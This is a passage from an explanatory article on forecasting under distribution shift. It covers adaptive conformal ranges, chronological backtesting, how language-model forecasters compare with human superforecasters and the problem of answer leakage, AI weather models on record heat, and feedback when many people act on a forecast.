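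All these methods measure coverage against recorded outcomes. In the shop where the strawberry forecast had fallen to 80, recorded sales always equalled the forecast. With no errors, ACI would narrow the range to exactly 80 punnets. After about 450 covered days, αₜ would pass 1. From then on, ACI would give an empty range every tenth day, which would bring the miss rate up to the 10% target without revealing the unmet demand.

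### Recovering faster after a break

After a break, an ordinary record of errors fills up with the large misses that the model made while it was still learning the new relation. They keep the range too wide long after the model has caught up. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, replace them. After each outcome, they refit the model to roughly the latest 250 records and recalculate its error on every one. To keep the errors honest, each must come from a fit that leaves out the record in question. For some kinds of model a shortcut avoids the refitting:

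error without record i = (outcomeᵢ − fitted valueᵢ)/(1 − Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the weight of the record's own outcome in its fitted value. In a plain average of ten records, Sᵢ is 0.1. If the average is 100 and one record is 109, the formula gives 9/0.9 = 10, which is right because the other nine average 99.

Jun and Ohn simulated 1,000 steps with a break after the first 250. The recalculated errors combined with ACI gave 90.5% coverage. The same kind of model with its original errors covered 95.5%, but its ranges were 43% wider. Several rival methods also averaged at least 90% over the whole run but did not reliably hold that level just after the break. The shortcut exists only for certain models, and the computing time per step grows with the square of the number of records in the window.

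The date of a break is sometimes known in advance, as with a change in market rules. Li points out that a trader bidding for tomorrow then needs the next range to be right, whereas an auditor reviewing a quarter needs about 10% of its outcomes to have fallen outside their ranges. For the trader, Li discards every error from before the break and builds the range from the new ones. If the new errors are independent, the expected gap between the range's true coverage and 90% shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of new errors. Li's formula limits the gap to about 11 percentage points after 49 errors. In simulations with a shift of five standard deviations, the gap at that stage averaged 3.5 points, compared with 8.1 for ACI and 5.2 for the best of five adaptive methods.

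For the auditor, Li restarts ACI on the announced date with a new width and temporarily larger steps. Over the first 50 forecasts after a simulated break, the gap between the share of misses and the target was 60% to 75% smaller than with ordinary ACI, though the method gives no guarantee about the next range.

A restart is wasteful if little changes on the date. When the simulation had no break, discarding the old errors left a gap of 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for one of the adaptive methods. Li also tested restarting on bond yields after 38 Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, and on the tenth day it did worse than all five adaptive methods. Of nine real announced breaks, only the Australian one was large enough to show a benefit in the data from restarting ACI. Even there, 50 days after the change, no method's range came within 45 points of the right coverage for the remaining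 351 days. The errors evidently kept changing after the official date, which a restart on that date could not fix. A known date is therefore a reason to watch the errors closely, but restarting makes sense only if there is good reason to expect a large shift.

### The cost of enforcing long-run coverage

Even perfect 90% ranges miss at irregular intervals. Over 1,000 days they miss 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. To keep the running total of misses closer to 100 than chance would, a method must sometimes change a range that was already correct.

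*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) calculates the effect of requiring the average miss rate after T steps to be within κT^(−β) of the target, where a larger β is stricter. It counts the steps on which a method's range and a perfect range disagree about whether the outcome is inside. When nothing in the world is changing, the lowest achievable count grows in proportion to √T for any β up to 1/2, as it does without the requirement. Above 1/2, it grows in proportion to T^β. If β is 0.7, making the series 100 times as long multiplies the lowest achievable count by 25, compared with 10 without the requirement. For a version of ACI whose step size shrinks to meet the same requirement, the count is multiplied by 50.

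The method that achieves the lowest growth rate uses ordinary conformal ranges until one more miss would violate the rule, and then gives an unlimited range. If one more covered outcome would violate the rule, it gives an empty range. With β = 1/2 and κ = 2, the rule lets average coverage be off by up to 6.3 percentage points after 1,000 days and 2 points after 10,000. Chance alone would almost never cause errors that large if the ranges were sound, so the method would rarely give an unlimited or empty range in calm times. That looks like a sensible setting for a grocer who orders every evening and has no auditor to satisfy. However, the method would be slow to react to a sudden change, because ordinary conformal ranges weight all past errors equally.

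### Testing in time order

A builder has to run the model through past data in chronological order to find out how large the errors will be and how useful the ranges are, because coverage guarantees don't show either.

For each forecast, the model must train only on data that was available at the time. A random split violates this rule because it puts data from after a change into the training set, so the model learns the new pattern before the test reaches it. The rule also applies to the choice of λ, any averages used to rescale the inputs, and figures that were corrected later. If outcomes are known only after 30 days, as with hospital readmissions, the training records have to stop 30 days before the forecast.

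The builder then scores each forecast before updating the model with the outcome. If the grocer updates first and scores afterwards, a gain of 0.1 shrinks every measured error by 10%, a gain of 0.5 halves it, and a gain of 1 reduces it to zero. A test in this order would always favour the model with the shortest memory, however badly it forecast.

Results for each regime belong in separate columns. The table compares two invented models over 950 calm days and the 50 days after a break.

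| | Calm days | After the break | All 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long memory: average miss in punnets | 10 | 40 | 11.5 |
| Short memory: average miss in punnets | 12 | 15 | 12.2 |
| Long memory: coverage of its 90% range | 92% | 52% | 90.0% |
| Short memory: coverage of its 90% range | 90% | 86% | 89.8% |

Overall, the long memory is more accurate and its coverage matches the target exactly. After the break, however, its errors are nearly three times as large as the short memory's, and almost half of the outcomes fall outside its range. The builder should set the boundaries between regimes from outside events, such as the day the supermarket opened, because choosing them by looking for large errors would make any model look poor. With 50 independent days, chance alone moves measured coverage by about four points, so the 86% could be chance, but the 52% is clear evidence of a fault.

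The test should include at least one break that nobody used for tuning. If the records contain two breaks, the builder can choose all settings on the first and keep the second for the final test, as the French electricity test in effect did with the lockdown. If they contain none, the builder can create one by cutting recorded demand by 40% from a chosen date, but this only tests the model on a break that someone thought of.

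Forecasters also need to compare every error with that of a simple rule, such as repeating yesterday's sales or those of the same weekday last week. A model that misses by 12 punnets on average is useful if the simple rule misses by 30, but not if the rule misses by 11. The simple rule is often hard to beat after a break in the sales pattern, because it uses only recent sales.

Finally, builders who run several models should check whether the models fail on the same days. Three models that each miss 10% of outcomes would all miss together on one day in 1,000 if their errors were independent. If all three learned from the same records, it could be nearly one day in ten. Averaging the forecasts also helps less when their errors are correlated. If each forecast is typically off by 10 punnets, the average of three is off by about 5.8 when the errors are independent, but by about 9.7 when their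 correlation is 0.9. Builders should measure the correlation after the break as well as before, since models that differ in calm periods can all be wrong in the same way when the old pattern stops. In Li's Australian case, switching to another of the methods tested would not have helped.

### Language models that forecast world events

By late 2026, the best systems built on language models forecast elections, conflicts and economic figures about as well as the best people. The most direct comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site that gives the same questions to AI systems ("bots") and to a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for a team of the top ten bots in the latest season. Zero would mean a tie, and negative scores mean the professionals won.

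| Season | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot team's score | −11.3 | −8.9 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −1.25 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places on a combined leaderboard, and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best. The weaker bots may have lowered its score. Shared errors could also have contributed, since many bots probably run on the same few language models.

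According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI came first in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants, in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. The speed of AI's improvement surprised people in the field. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considers language models close to the best people on social and political questions, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete.

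The third comparison is with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. A few months earlier, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had expected this to happen around November. But its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the newest models, so the institute adjusts the scores for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares current AI systems with a fixed record of superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable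 with time. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price, which implies a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared the 527 forecasters tested by August with a rule that just copies this price. Among those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the rule, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 25 of every 500 forecasters who were no better than the market would appear to beat it at the usual 5% threshold. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median both came close to the rule. So even if AI systems match superforecasters on these questions, that doesn't show that either group adds anything to the market price.

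#### Leakage

Testing a language model on past questions is much quicker than waiting for new events, but its training data may contain the answers to questions settled before the data's cutoff date. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that testers often can't check for this because they lack clear information about the training data. They add that a stronger model can score worse than a weaker one just because its training data end earlier.

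Web search can also expose a model to later information, because a page published before the event may have been updated since. When Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasters, they supplied only news published by a cut-off date, such as 15 January 2026 for a question about US tariffs on India, and used later articles to determine the outcome. This controls what the model receives during the test but can't remove anything it learned in earlier training.

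Even a little leaked information can change the result of a test on past questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such test, in which an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If the system read ten results per question and the leaks fell at random, about 15% of questions would have had at least one. If every leak gave away the answer, the score on the clean questions would be about 0.128, clearly worse than the superforecasters'. The actual effect may have been far smaller, but a lead of 0.003 is too small to show that the system was better. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid the problem by using only questions that are still open when the forecasters answer.

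Paleka and colleagues offer a partial test for forecasts whose outcomes are years away. They ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent, because inconsistency is a warning that the forecasts may be wrong. For example, the probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both. Some of these checks had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy across the models they tried. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and when they built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to pass the checks, its accuracy didn't improve.

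### Forecasts that leave the weather alone

The weather doesn't respond to forecasts, so past records are a fair test of a new model without the corrections that hospitals and shops require. AI weather models learn from decades of records instead of simulating the physics of the atmosphere. They do very well on ordinary days, but their average accuracy could be high even if they fail on the days when warnings matter.

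*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined this for temperatures over land throughout 2022. It compared two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with and without a standard statistical correction to the latter. All three produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that together show what might happen. A record meant a temperature higher than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. The first two rows are for forecasts three days ahead.

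| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Physics, corrected | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error relative to physics | −25% | −17% | −14% | |
| Error in the probability of a record, relative to physics | −24% | −21% | −14% | |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The AI models' advantage on records was about as large as on ordinary days, and it held in every region and at every lead time up to five days. Their probabilities were also reliable. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 forecast about as many records as occurred, whereas 48% more occurred than the physics ensemble had forecast. The corrected version of the physics ensemble forecast too many.

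Zhang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion earlier in 2026, finding that AI models underestimate record heat. Wessel and colleagues argue that the comparison with physics models was unfair, because Zhang and colleagues mostly tested AI models that give a single temperature. Training on squared error makes such a model forecast the average of the possible temperatures, weighted by their probability. If there is a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 36°C, the model forecasts 37.2°C, which is 4.8 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 42°C. A single run of a physics model simulates one possible outcome, which will sometimes be 42°C.

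Scoring forecasts only on the days that turned out to set records makes this worse. A forecaster who always announced 42°C would have no error on those days and an error of six degrees on all the others. Wessel and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the forecast probability of a record on every day, whether or not one occurred. Their argument is convincing on this point, but it doesn't make single-value AI forecasts safe for heat warnings, because someone who sees only "37.2" still has no indication of the danger.

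The study covers one year and one variable. Wessel and colleagues mention earlier case studies in which AI models had trouble predicting the intensity of extreme events, such as the peak winds of storms outside the tropics. Many of those studies also used single-value forecasts, so they may have the same flaw, but success with heat doesn't show that AI models can predict the intensity of other extremes. Hurricane forecasts need their own test, which should score a storm's path and peak wind separately, because a model can place the storm correctly and still underestimate its strength.

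### When more people act on the forecast

Such a test uses only outcomes from when fewer people acted on the forecast, so a model can pass every step and still fail at full scale, as a routing app can after a small pilot. On the road with the 10-minute delay, each minute of forecast delay shortened the real one by 1.5 minutes. In a trial with a tenth of the drivers, the figure might be 0.15 minutes. A forecast of 8.7 minutes would then be correct, since 10 − 0.15 × 8.7 is about 8.7. If the company releases the app to everyone and it still forecasts 8.7 minutes, enough drivers avoid the road to eliminate the delay. ACI would widen the range until it covered the recorded delays again, but the wider range wouldn't show that the app caused the misses.

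Forecasts of world events are moving in this direction. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi whenever its AI's forecasts indicate that a price is wrong, and that its $100,000 portfolio gained 6% in about three months. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. If such bets become large enough to move prices, bots that use those prices will be drawing partly on one another's forecasts. Forecasts copied from the market would then no longer be an independent standard for judging the bots.

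Weather models are safer only when they forecast the weather itself. A heat warning can lead people to run their air conditioning early or leave town, so a power company that uses the same warning to forecast demand faces feedback. The company's old test results come from years when warnings were less accurate or people trusted them less.

More past data can't fill this gap. The builder can introduce the app gradually and repeat the test at each stage, for example when a tenth, a quarter and then half of drivers have it. If the errors grow as more drivers use the app, but not on comparison roads, the builder should estimate β again before going further. The builder should also record what the forecast is meant to improve, such as time spent in traffic, because a fall in accuracy isn't always a reason to stop, as the hospital's warnings showed.
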